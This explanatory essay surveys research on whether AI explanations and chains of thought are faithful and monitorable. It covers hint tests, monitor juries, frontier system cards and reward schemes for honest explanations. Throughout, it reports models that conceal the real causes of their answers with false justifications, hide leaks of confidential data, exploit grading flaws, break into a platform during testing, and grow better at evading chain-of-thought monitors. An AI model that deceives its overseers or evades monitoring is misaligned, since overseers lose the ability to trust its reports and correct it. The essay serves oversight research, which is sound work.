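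Camburu and colleagues tried two designs. In the first, the model chose a label and then explained it. It labeled about 84% of the pairs correctly, but when the researchers read its explanations for 80 correct labels, they judged only 35% of the explanations correct. In the second, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone. The best version labeled about 82% of pairs correctly, and 64% of its explanations were correct.

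In the second design, the explanation determines the label because the second network has nothing else to go on. This is an important advantage, but it doesn't show why the first network wrote that explanation. The researchers' scores don't show this either, since they measured whether an explanation was a good argument for the label.

The same data contain a real version of the postcode problem. Earlier researchers had found that a network that sees only the second sentence can label 67% of pairs correctly by exploiting accidental patterns, such as the word "nobody" appearing mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained a similar network to write explanations from the second sentence alone, and only about 7 of the 100 they checked were correct. They concluded that correct explanations are much harder to produce from accidental patterns than correct labels. This is true of a network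 that can't see the first sentence, but one that sees both can choose the label from the accidental pattern and use the first sentence to write a good explanation, just as model B reads the symptoms only to write them up.

Researchers had asked whether attention weights, which are taken from inside the network, mattered as much as they seemed to. Written explanations made them ask whether the text corresponded to anything inside the network at all. Jacovi and Goldberg used systems that write explanations to illustrate how an explanation can be plausible without any guarantee that it is faithful.

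### Faithfulness in a chain of thought

A chain of thought seems more promising because it comes before the answer and can influence it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. They argue that this is a mistake unless somebody checks the chain by other means. One reason is that language models do many things in parallel. A model asked for the square root of 144 might recall the answer, calculate it and match it to similar problems at the same time, while the text describes a single method.

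Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if its reasoning is sound, its steps affect the answer, and it discloses all the relevant causes, though it need not disclose every internal operation. Requiring sound reasoning makes this definition stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, which is awkward for oversight. Suppose model B wrote, "I am refusing treatment because of the patient's postcode." This would be an accurate account of terrible reasoning, and the hospital would need to know it. The explanation would be faithful by the 2020 definition but not by the stricter one.

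Other recent papers distinguish faithfulness from correctness. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that a model can make a wrong prediction and faithfully explain how it got there. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a reasoning step faithful if the network's internal values encode its content and this encoding helps to cause the output. A step can meet this definition and still be wrong.

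An explanation can be true and still be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then justifies the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The justification is true, and a doctor could use it to check the diagnosis, but the model did not use that reasoning to reach its answer.

Researchers disagree about whether a faithful explanation must be complete. Suppose a model switches to answer B when the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favors it, but its chain of thought discusses only the subject matter. Many researchers would call this explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that it may only be incomplete. A short text can't include everything that happened in the network, and the reasoning it does include may still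 have helped produce the answer, perhaps because the professor's opinion influenced that reasoning first.

Consistency is easier to achieve. Model B cites symptoms whenever someone asks for its reasons, so its explanations are consistent with one another. *Position* (2026), a paper about self-consistency in language models, describes a stricter kind, in which the model's behavior must match what its chain of thought identifies as decisive. Model B would fail this test, because deleting the symptoms from a file wouldn't change its answer.

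Some researchers define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026). Researchers can measure this, but an explanation can predict behavior well and still describe the wrong process. In a study cited by Barez and colleagues, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That description predicts the answer to every sum the model gets right, even though the model didn't add that way.

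An explanation that predicts the model's behavior may be enough if an overseer only wants to know what the model will do on inputs similar to those already tested. It is less reassuring for inputs unlike those tested, because two processes that agree on ordinary cases can give different results on unfamiliar ones.

### What informed oversight requires beyond faithfulness

A faithful explanation describes how the system produced an output, but it can still leave an overseer uninformed. Informed oversight requires the overseer to know everything the system knew and to judge it correctly.

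The largest causes of an output may not be the ones an overseer cares about. Suppose a third model refers patients to a specialist if their score is above 5.2. One patient scores 5.3, with 4.0 points for test results, 1.0 for age and 0.3 for postcode. An explanation that mentions only the test results and age accurately describes the main causes and covers 94% of the score. But without the postcode points the score would have been 5.0, and the model would not have referred the patient. The explanation therefore omits a factor that changed the decision, and it is the one the hospital would object to.

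The system may also have information that did not affect its output. Suppose a model recommends an antibiotic and accurately explains that it chose the drug because of the type of infection and the patient's penicillin allergy. The patient also takes a heart medicine that is dangerous to combine with this antibiotic. The model has learned about the interaction and would describe it if asked, but did not use this information in making the recommendation. A complete and faithful list of the recommendation's causes would therefore omit the interaction, but informed oversight requires the overseer to know about it.

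An overseer can learn what she needs without a faithful explanation. The art critic in Christiano's example could catch the plagiarizing AI by seeing which paintings it had looked up, regardless of what it wrote about its inspiration.

Finally, the overseer has to judge the information correctly. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three AI models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. In one case, the analysis claimed that null characters in a piece of text would make the program reserve too little memory for it. This was wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the same null character. All three jurors accepted the analysis, while two human reviewers rejected it. The jury was right in 42% of 59 cases, while calling every analysis correct would have been right in 53%. The jurors already had the code, so a more faithful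 account of how the model reached its conclusion would not have corrected their misunderstanding of the code.

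## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests have found

Researchers mostly test faithfulness by experiment. They change a fact in the prompt, such as the postcode in a patient's file, or a sentence in the chain of thought. Then they run the model again and check whether the effect on its answer is what the explanation implies.

### Removing the cited words

When an explanation picks out parts of the input, researchers can delete those parts and see what happens to the answer. Suppose a hospital tests a model that uses both symptoms and postcode. Given a patient's whole file, the model puts the probability of lead poisoning at 0.90, and its explanation cites only the symptoms. Researchers calculate two scores:

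comprehensiveness = P(whole input) − P(input without the cited words)

sufficiency = P(whole input) − P(cited words alone)

Here P is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Suppose P falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when the researchers delete the symptoms, and to 0.55 when they delete everything else. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60, which is high, so the symptoms clearly mattered. Sufficiency is 0.35. Despite the name, a good explanation should score near zero on sufficiency, and 0.35 is well above that, so something the explanation left out probably mattered too.

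Both scores can mislead. If a model can use the street name once the postcode is gone, comprehensiveness will be close to zero even if the explanation was right to cite the postcode. Deletion also produces strange fragments of text, and the probability may fall because the model has not seen text like that before. Deleting the same number of random words gives a useful baseline for this effect.

Good scores on both measures are reasonable evidence that the cited words drove a particular answer. But the scores don't depend on what the explanation claims about those words. "The anemia suggests lead poisoning" and "the anemia rules out lead poisoning" cite the same word and would get the same scores.

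### Planting a hint

A written explanation may omit the real cause of a model's answer, and researchers may not know what to delete to test for it. They can avoid this problem by adding a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

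Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt contained several solved examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A for the new question but didn't mention the pattern. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as using the chain of thought to rationalize answers that came from superficial cues.

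In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

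Calculating these rates requires knowing which answers the hint changed, which is hard because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 20% of runs without the hint and in 60% with it. Some of the runs with the hint might have produced that answer anyway, so the hint changed the answer in between 40% and 60% of runs, but nobody can tell which ones.

Suppose a hint changes the model's answer in 40% to 60% of runs, and the model mentions the hint in 15% of all runs, only ever when the hint changed its answer. The disclosure rate, which is the share of changed answers where the model mentions the hint, is then between 25% (15/60) and 37.5% (15/40). *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for a similar quantity, the share of influenced answers that a monitor catches.

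Failing the test means that someone relying on the chain of thought would have missed a cause of the answer, but not that the rest of the reasoning was fake. Zaman and Srivastava object that such reasoning may be incomplete but still have helped produce the answer, and their objection has some experimental support. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

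A model that mentions a planted hint passes the test, but it may still omit other causes of its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives contradictory answers. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, citing different facts each time. The model was probably biased toward yes, which neither explanation mentions. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

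### Cutting short or altering the chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the model's reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they cut Claude models' chains of thought short, added mistakes to them, and paraphrased them.

Suppose a model writes five steps to calculate the dose of a drug. Researchers can delete the last three and make it answer immediately. If it gives the same answer in 90 out of 100 such problems, the last three steps rarely mattered. They can also change the patient's weight in step two from 70 to 80 kilograms and let the model continue. If the answer depends on that step, the dose should change. If it stays the same, the model either corrected the error or didn't use the step.

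Lanham and colleagues found that models could still reach the correct answer when their reasoning was cut short or contained errors. The results varied, and *Lie to Me* describes faithfulness as depending jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

If the answer stays the same after these changes, it didn't depend on the text, but the text could still be accurate, because the model might do the same calculation internally and then write it down correctly. A changed answer must have depended on the text, though the text may still conceal the real reason. For example, suppose a hospital model writes "this patient is at high risk" because of the patient's postcode, and then recommends treatment because of that sentence. Replacing "high" with "low" would change the recommendation, so the model would pass the test without ever mentioning the postcode.

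Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match each kind of test to a different failure:

| Test | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|
| Planting a hint | The model settled on an answer and then made up reasons for it |
| Altering or removing steps | The model needed to write the text in order to compute, but the text doesn't describe the computation |
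| Paraphrasing | The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see |

In a paraphrasing test, researchers reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the model was using something in the wording other than its meaning. No single test detects all three failures, so Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish the results of several.

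### Comparing stated causes with measured ones

Researchers can also list many possible causes of an answer and measure them all, rather than testing one hint at a time. Matton and colleagues did this in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) with concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or symptoms. They used a second language model to rewrite the question with one concept changed, and estimated how much each change affected the answer. They then compared each concept's effect with how important the explanations implied it was.

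The hospital's two models from earlier illustrate the method. Both write the same explanations, but model A uses the symptoms and blood count, while model B uses only the postcode. Suppose the researchers get these results:

| Factor | Share of explanations that cite it | Effect on model A's answer | Effect on model B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Blood count | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
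| Postcode | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Age | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A factor's effect is the average change in the probability of recommending treatment. The score, which can range from −1 to 1, is the correlation between each factor's effect and the share of explanations that cite it. It is 0.99 for model A and −0.67 for model B. The models gave the same explanations, but their scores differ because the score also depends on what the models did.

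Matton and colleagues used their method to find explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and medical explanations that were misleading about which evidence had mattered. The method is closer to what an overseer needs than a hint test is, because the causes it examines were already in the question. But someone has to list the right factors. If the researchers had left out the postcode, model B would have shown no effects, and they would have known that something was missing but not what. And because the correlation is a single score, it reveals little about a factor that decides only a few cases.

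### Do the tests measure only consistency?

According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object that existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. A hint test, for instance, uses only the model's answers with and without the hint and its written explanation. Two networks that always produced the same outputs would get the same score, even if the explanations correctly described how only one of them worked.

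They are right about what the tests measure, but inconsistency can still be enough to show that an explanation is wrong. If a model's explanation is that the symptoms decided its answer, and no change to the symptoms ever affects that answer, researchers can reject the explanation without looking inside the network. Consistency is much weaker evidence that an explanation is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added the digits and carried the one was consistent with its answers, but researchers who looked inside the network found a different method.

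Other researchers accept that they are measuring behavior and try to do it well. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a measure called normalized simulatability gain. A second model sees the first model's answer and chain of thought for one question, and predicts its answer to a similar question. The measure is the improvement over predictions made without the chain of thought, as a share of the largest possible improvement:

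gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.3. Researchers can use this measure on models whose internals they cannot access, and Davies and Bearman note that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* evaluated 18 leading models. But even a high gain doesn't prove that the model used the reasoning in its explanation.

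### When an unfaithful chain of thought is still useful

An overseer who wants to catch one kind of misbehavior doesn't need a full account of the model's reasoning. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued this in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. They asked whether a model's chain of thought (CoT) contains enough information to detect a behavior, even if it would fail a test of faithfulness.

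A model can follow a simple hint, such as an answer recommended by a professor, without any reasoning, so it is not surprising that its chain of thought often leaves out the hint. But if a model can't plan a complicated attack on a computer system without writing out the plan, the plan will appear in the text. In that case, a low rate of mentioning simple hints is a poor guide to how often an overseer would miss the attack.

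This shifts attention from faithfulness to monitorability, which is how well a given monitor can detect a given behavior from the reasoning text and output. The monitor is usually another AI model. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* follows Guan and colleagues (2025) in scoring monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of good cases not flagged)

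A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and leaves 90% of good ones alone scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it leaves no good cases alone. One that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.25.

A real incident supports METR's view. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity but was not running at the time. This is the company's own judgment about what its monitor would have done, so it is weaker evidence than a test.

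*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organizations, similarly recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. It acknowledges that monitoring will miss some misbehavior and that the opportunity to monitor may be fragile. METR's argument depends on models needing to write in order to do anything complicated, which may not remain true.

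### Four properties that need separate evidence

Li and colleagues argue that researchers often use evidence for one property of a chain of thought to support a claim about another. They distinguish four:

| Property | Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any reasoning? | What the developer discloses |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | Measurements of the network's internal values, and experiments that change them |
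| Behavioral monitorability | Can a particular monitor detect a particular property? | The monitor's accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple baseline |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the network that controls the behavior? | Changes to that part that alter the behavior predictably |

Visibility is the easiest to establish and the least informative, and its value depends on which text the observer sees. A developer may show a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, and the summary may leave out the model's doubts and changes of mind. An explanation written for users may differ even more from the original, because the developer wants it to be clear or persuasive.

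Li and colleagues tested whether the properties occur together in two case studies. In one, they had evidence about the network's internals, but the monitor did badly. In the other, the monitor did perfectly, but they could not verify that the chain of thought was faithful.

### A monitor that failed

The first study used 200 tasks in which a model looked for security vulnerabilities in computer code. The main model was DeepSeek-14B, a small reasoning model whose internal values researchers can inspect. Li and colleagues fed the model's analyses back into it and trained probes on its internal values, each to predict whether an analysis contained a certain step, such as identifying a vulnerability or tracing where data came from.

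In 84% to 98% of pairs, depending on the step, the probes gave a higher score to the analysis that contained the step than to the one that did not. However, a classifier given only the words did about as well. The probes might therefore have been detecting the text the network was processing, which would reveal nothing about how it had reached its answer.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the internal values. They took the direction that the probe used to detect when the model identified a vulnerability, and replaced each value along it with an average. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they did the same with random directions. Of the 27 analyses that had identified a vulnerability, 13 no longer did so after the intervention. This is some evidence that the content of the reasoning influenced the answer, but it is not strong, because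 the difference from random directions was modest and the researchers did not correct for running multiple statistical tests.

They then gave the analyses and the reference answers to the jury that accepted the mistaken claim about null characters. All three jurors were OpenAI models. The jury labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the researchers compared its labels with a human reviewer's. They repeated this for two larger models.

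| Model that wrote the analyses | Cases | Jury's accuracy, three labels | Accuracy of always choosing "correct" | Jury's accuracy, correct or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 59 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

With three labels ("correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect"), the jury did worse than a rule that called every analysis correct. When the researchers combined "partially correct" and "incorrect", the jury beat that rule, but not by a statistically significant margin. The jury erred mainly by being too lenient. Of the 34 analyses that the human reviewer judged incorrect across the three models, it called only 4 incorrect and 27 partially correct. With stricter instructions, it made the opposite mistake and accepted almost nothing.

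The task was difficult, but a second human expert, given the same material as the jury, agreed moderately with the first. Their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's agreement with either expert was about 0.15.

These numbers understate how well monitors do in general, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose cases that monitors tend to get wrong. A jury of models from three companies was better at separating correct analyses from the rest, with an accuracy of 0.71 for DeepSeek-14B, although this was an exploratory test with many missing votes. The study shows that a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, not that security reasoning is impossible to monitor. A developer who blamed the chain of thought might spend months making it more detailed when the problem was the monitor.

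### A monitor that succeeded

The other study used the hint about a Stanford professor. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-14B on 398 questions, each in four versions: without a hint, with a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer, with the user's own belief in that answer, and with a wrong answer moved to the first position. The professor's endorsement had the largest effect, followed by the user's belief and then the answer's position. The model chose the professor's wrong answer 112 times, including 48 times on questions it had answered correctly without the hint.

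A monitor was then given the question, the chain of thought, the final answer and the answer key, and it correctly classified the answer as changed or unchanged in all 22 cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be as low as 85%. More importantly, every changed answer was wrong and every unchanged one was right, so anyone with the answer key could have classified all 22 correctly without reading the chain of thought.

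To find out where the hint acted inside the network, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model with and without the hint, copied some internal values from the run without it into the run with it, and measured how much of the original preference for the right answer came back:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the hinted one. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it, and 1 after patching, then R is 3/6, or 0.5. If a compact part of the network were responsible, patching it should restore much more in cases where the hint changed the answer than in similar cases where it didn't.

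Seven versions of this experiment failed to find such a part. A search through the network found some promising locations, but their effect disappeared in further tests. The hint may act through many parts of the network at once, or the method may be too crude to find the right part.

The chains of thought mentioned the professor in 73% of the selected cases, so many would have passed a hint test. But how often a chain of thought mentioned the professor had almost no correlation (0.006) with how much patching restored. The sample had only 30 cases, so this doesn't rule out a connection. Li and colleagues claim only that nobody had verified the reasoning, not that it was unfaithful.

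### Why evidence for one is not evidence for the other

Faithfulness depends on the text and the network that produced it, while monitorability also depends on who is reading. If a hospital replaces a poor monitor with a better one, the model becomes more monitorable without any change in how faithful its explanations are. Li and colleagues cite work by Anwar and colleagues that divides a monitor's errors into those caused by information missing from the chain of thought and those caused by the monitor's failure to use information that is there. Better faithfulness can reduce only the errors caused by missing information.

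A monitor can also succeed when the text it reads is unfaithful. Suppose model B writes "taking everything into account" whenever the postcode decided the case, and only then. A monitor could learn to flag this phrase and catch every such decision, even though the phrase does not describe the reason. This would be useful to the hospital while the pattern lasted, but an update to the model could remove the phrase, so the hospital would have no reason to expect the monitor to keep working.

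Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which links in their argument they have tested and which they have assumed. They give the example of a university that wants to know whether an AI tutor gives in to false claims of authority. Based on their second study, the university could use the monitor to flag influenced answers in cases like those tested. It could only assume that the tutor's answers were based on the written reasoning, because nobody had altered the reasoning to test this. It should not show students the chain of thought as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

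This standard is sensible, although it makes most claims about chains of thought quite narrow. It also avoids mistaking a failure to prove faithfulness for proof of unfaithfulness. The monitor may be enough for a university that only needs to catch bad answers, but informed oversight also requires the overseer to know the reasons behind the answers.

### Where frontier models stand

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It added that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

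OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. A second model acts as the monitor and answers questions about what Astra did. Some questions ask whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer. Others ask which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it did something undesirable, such as exploiting a flaw in how a coding task was graded. OpenAI varied what the monitor could see:

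| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the chain of thought is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought and actions | Lower at most lengths |

These results come from tests in which nobody encouraged the model to avoid detection. Monitors that could see the chain of thought still did much better than those that saw only actions. Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less before it answered, and more often writing nothing or almost nothing. On several tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought.

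Two tasks were exceptions. In one, a health question included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Turpin and colleagues found the same failure in 2023 in far less capable models. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The reasoning became less informative about the opinion's influence while the final answers became more informative, which is a good reason to test the two separately.

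A higher score was not always a good sign, and an average over many tasks does not show why the scores differed. On a task in which both models leaked confidential figures, Astra's actions were easier to catch because it concealed the leak less skillfully. OpenAI noted that Astra was no less intent on concealing it. On other tasks, the scores differed because the monitor had misread harmless reasoning as suspicious.

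Astra can do far more without writing any reasoning, and this is the change that matters most for METR's argument. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) which suggest that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. The more a model can do without writing, the fewer kinds of misbehavior have to appear in its text. OpenAI does not plan to let customers turn reasoning off, but Astra sometimes writes almost nothing even with reasoning on.

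OpenAI released the model because other tests indicated that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI also said that if future models showed similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehavior.

Another warning sign is controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented low controllability as reassuring. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra's controllability was substantially higher than its predecessors'. Davies and Bearman caution that a model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it to hide anything, though they think a model would probably need it to hide something deliberately.

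They also compared what the leading developers disclose. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning as part of an automated audit. The problem appears consistently in these scores but is less common in the company's more powerful models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The company does not systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports. No leading developer publishes a full set of such tests, and each uses its own methods, so outsiders cannot rank the models on faithfulness.

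Later reports reached similar conclusions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) examined how training and design affect chain-of-thought controllability and the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. Models that predicted text better before any further training also reasoned better without one, and some design changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI called both measures imperfect proxies but concluded that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

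thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is better than Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. On December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its own tests before release. This matters because AISI is not judging its own products.

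In one of AISI's experiments, a monitor did worse when it could also read the chain of thought. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses, or the two models may have had similar blind spots, a risk that AISI raised. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. In OpenAI's own tests of Astra, access to the chain of thought had helped the monitor, so a developer would have to test its own monitor on its own tasks to know which effect to expect.

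## Training a model to explain itself for approval

Plausible excuses, like those that may have misled GPT-6.2 Astra, can become more common if training rewards explanations that please their readers. Developers could instead reward informative explanations. They would then need to measure informativeness and make sure that a system doesn't lose more than it gains by admitting a fault.

### Paying an agent to show its work

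In his 2016 post on informed oversight, Christiano considered having agent A "show its work" by giving the overseer, B, information that helps B judge its output. In his example, where A plagiarizes a painting, A could name the painting it copied. But if A's reward is just B's score for the painting, A has no reason to reveal the source, because B would then score the copy much lower.

One way around this is to train a second agent to explain A's outputs, since this agent would lose nothing if A's score fell. However, it starts from the finished picture, as B does, so it also has to search for the source and may lack information that A had.

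The other way is to have A write the explanation and to reward it for the painting and the explanation together. A then maximizes

B + λ · Info

where B is the overseer's score, Info measures how informative the explanation is, and λ sets how much informativeness counts. Suppose A has three options with the following scores:

| What the agent does | B | Info | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 2 |
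|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paints an original work | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Copies and hides the source | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copies and discloses the source | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Original work beats copying with a hidden source only if 0.8 + 0.1λ > 0.9, which requires λ > 1. It beats copying with a disclosed source only if 0.8 + 0.1λ > 0.3 + 0.9λ, which requires λ < 0.625. No value of λ meets both conditions, so A always does best by copying. It does better to hide the source if λ is below two thirds and to disclose it if λ is higher.

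The original painting scores low on Info because its painter has little to disclose. If λ is large, the painter can therefore score higher by plagiarizing and admitting it.

If B instead scored the original painting 0.85, any λ between 0.5 and about 0.69 would make A paint it. But a developer would have trouble finding this range, because checking whether a given λ works requires knowing which paintings are copies. The same λ would also have to suit every other kind of output A produces.

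### Separate rewards

Christiano's alternative was to optimize the answer for B's score and the explanation for Info separately, so the developer no longer has to choose λ. Suppose B scores the painting after reading the explanation. If A copies, disclosing the source raises Info from 0 to 0.9, so training on Info favors disclosure. Once the source is disclosed, B gives the copy only 0.3, compared with 0.8 for original work, so training on B's score favors original work.

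Christiano had doubts about this too. The explanation can disclose only what the network can put into words, and training on B rewards any change that makes copying harder to explain. For example, a network might come to rely on sources that it absorbed during training and cannot name. The scheme also needs a good measure of Info. If the measure is how much an explanation changes B's opinion, an invented story about the painter's inspiration could score well. B can check a named source by comparing the two pictures, but has no similar way to check the story.

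In 2017, Saunders proposed a different solution, which he called generalizing explanations. The overseer scores each action before reading its explanation, but remembers all earlier explanations. Info rewards only information the overseer could not have worked out from what it already knew.

With λ = 1, the first copied painting gets 0.9 from B, who doesn't recognize it, and 0.9 for a full explanation of the trick, for a total of 1.8, twice what original work earns. When A tries the same trick again, B recognizes it and gives it 0.3, and the explanation contains nothing new, so original work is now the better choice. A is rewarded for each trick only once, much as a software company pays a bounty to the first person who reports a security flaw.

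A has no incentive to save its tricks for later, because each action is a separate episode and A maximizes only the current episode's reward. But A's explanation has to help B with more than one picture. If A says only "This is a copy of that painting", B learns about a single copy. If A explains that it takes obscure paintings, mirrors them and changes the colors, B can look for other pictures made the same way. B might also study records of A's computation for signs that tend to accompany the trick.

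Saunders acknowledged that his scheme makes explanations much harder to learn, since each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once. An agent may also learn a trick before it learns to explain it, and until then the overseer cannot detect the problem. If nobody can explain a trick in a way that generalizes, the scheme doesn't help. These are serious limitations for an agent whose tricks rest on millions of small regularities in its training data.

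### What preference training does to explanations

Ordinary preference training gives explanations no separate reward for being informative. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested how this affects a model's explanations when the model may have reached its answer in a way the prompt forbade. In their Math Book setting, the prompt gave a language model an algebra problem, a "math book" of solutions that included the one to that problem, and an instruction not to use them. In the BiasQA setting, the model chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence that named somebody's profession, such as toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

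To test whether the model followed the instruction, the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word like "person". The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was 18.1 percentage points more accurate with the original solution than with the unrelated one, but the share of responses that mentioned using the book was only 1.6 points higher.

A reward model cannot detect this mismatch, because it receives only the text. A response that takes the answer from the book and adds algebra to fit can be identical to one that works the answer out. Only an admission would show the reward model that the response broke the instruction. Ferreira and colleagues found that one widely used type of reward model scored correct answers lower when the response included an admission of using the book, so the way to get the highest reward was to use the book without admitting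 it.

They then used this reward model to pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt:

| Measure | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book, correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book, responses that admit using the solutions | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA, stereotypical answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA, responses that admit using the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The Math Book result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a good reward model picks correct answers whether or not the language model cheated to get them. The advantage from having the solution also shrank, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. BiasQA is better evidence because the effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points without a matching rise in admissions.

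The researchers also trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each prompt, they sampled ten responses and paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the prompt contained the solution or profession, and the explanation did not disclose that the model used it.

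### Showing the reward model what caused the answer

To fix this, the researchers gave the reward model the missing information. Before the reward model scored a response, a program checked whether removing the solution or profession changed the answer. If it did, the program added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used it, even if the response already said so. The model could therefore no longer get a higher score by hiding it.

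The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations, based on the majority answer from 16 responses. It uses the version of the remedy that adds the sentence only if a correct or stereotypical answer disappears when the researchers remove the cue.

| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| DPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model | 34.0% | 9.8% |
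| The same, with added admissions | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| DPO with the 27-billion-parameter reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
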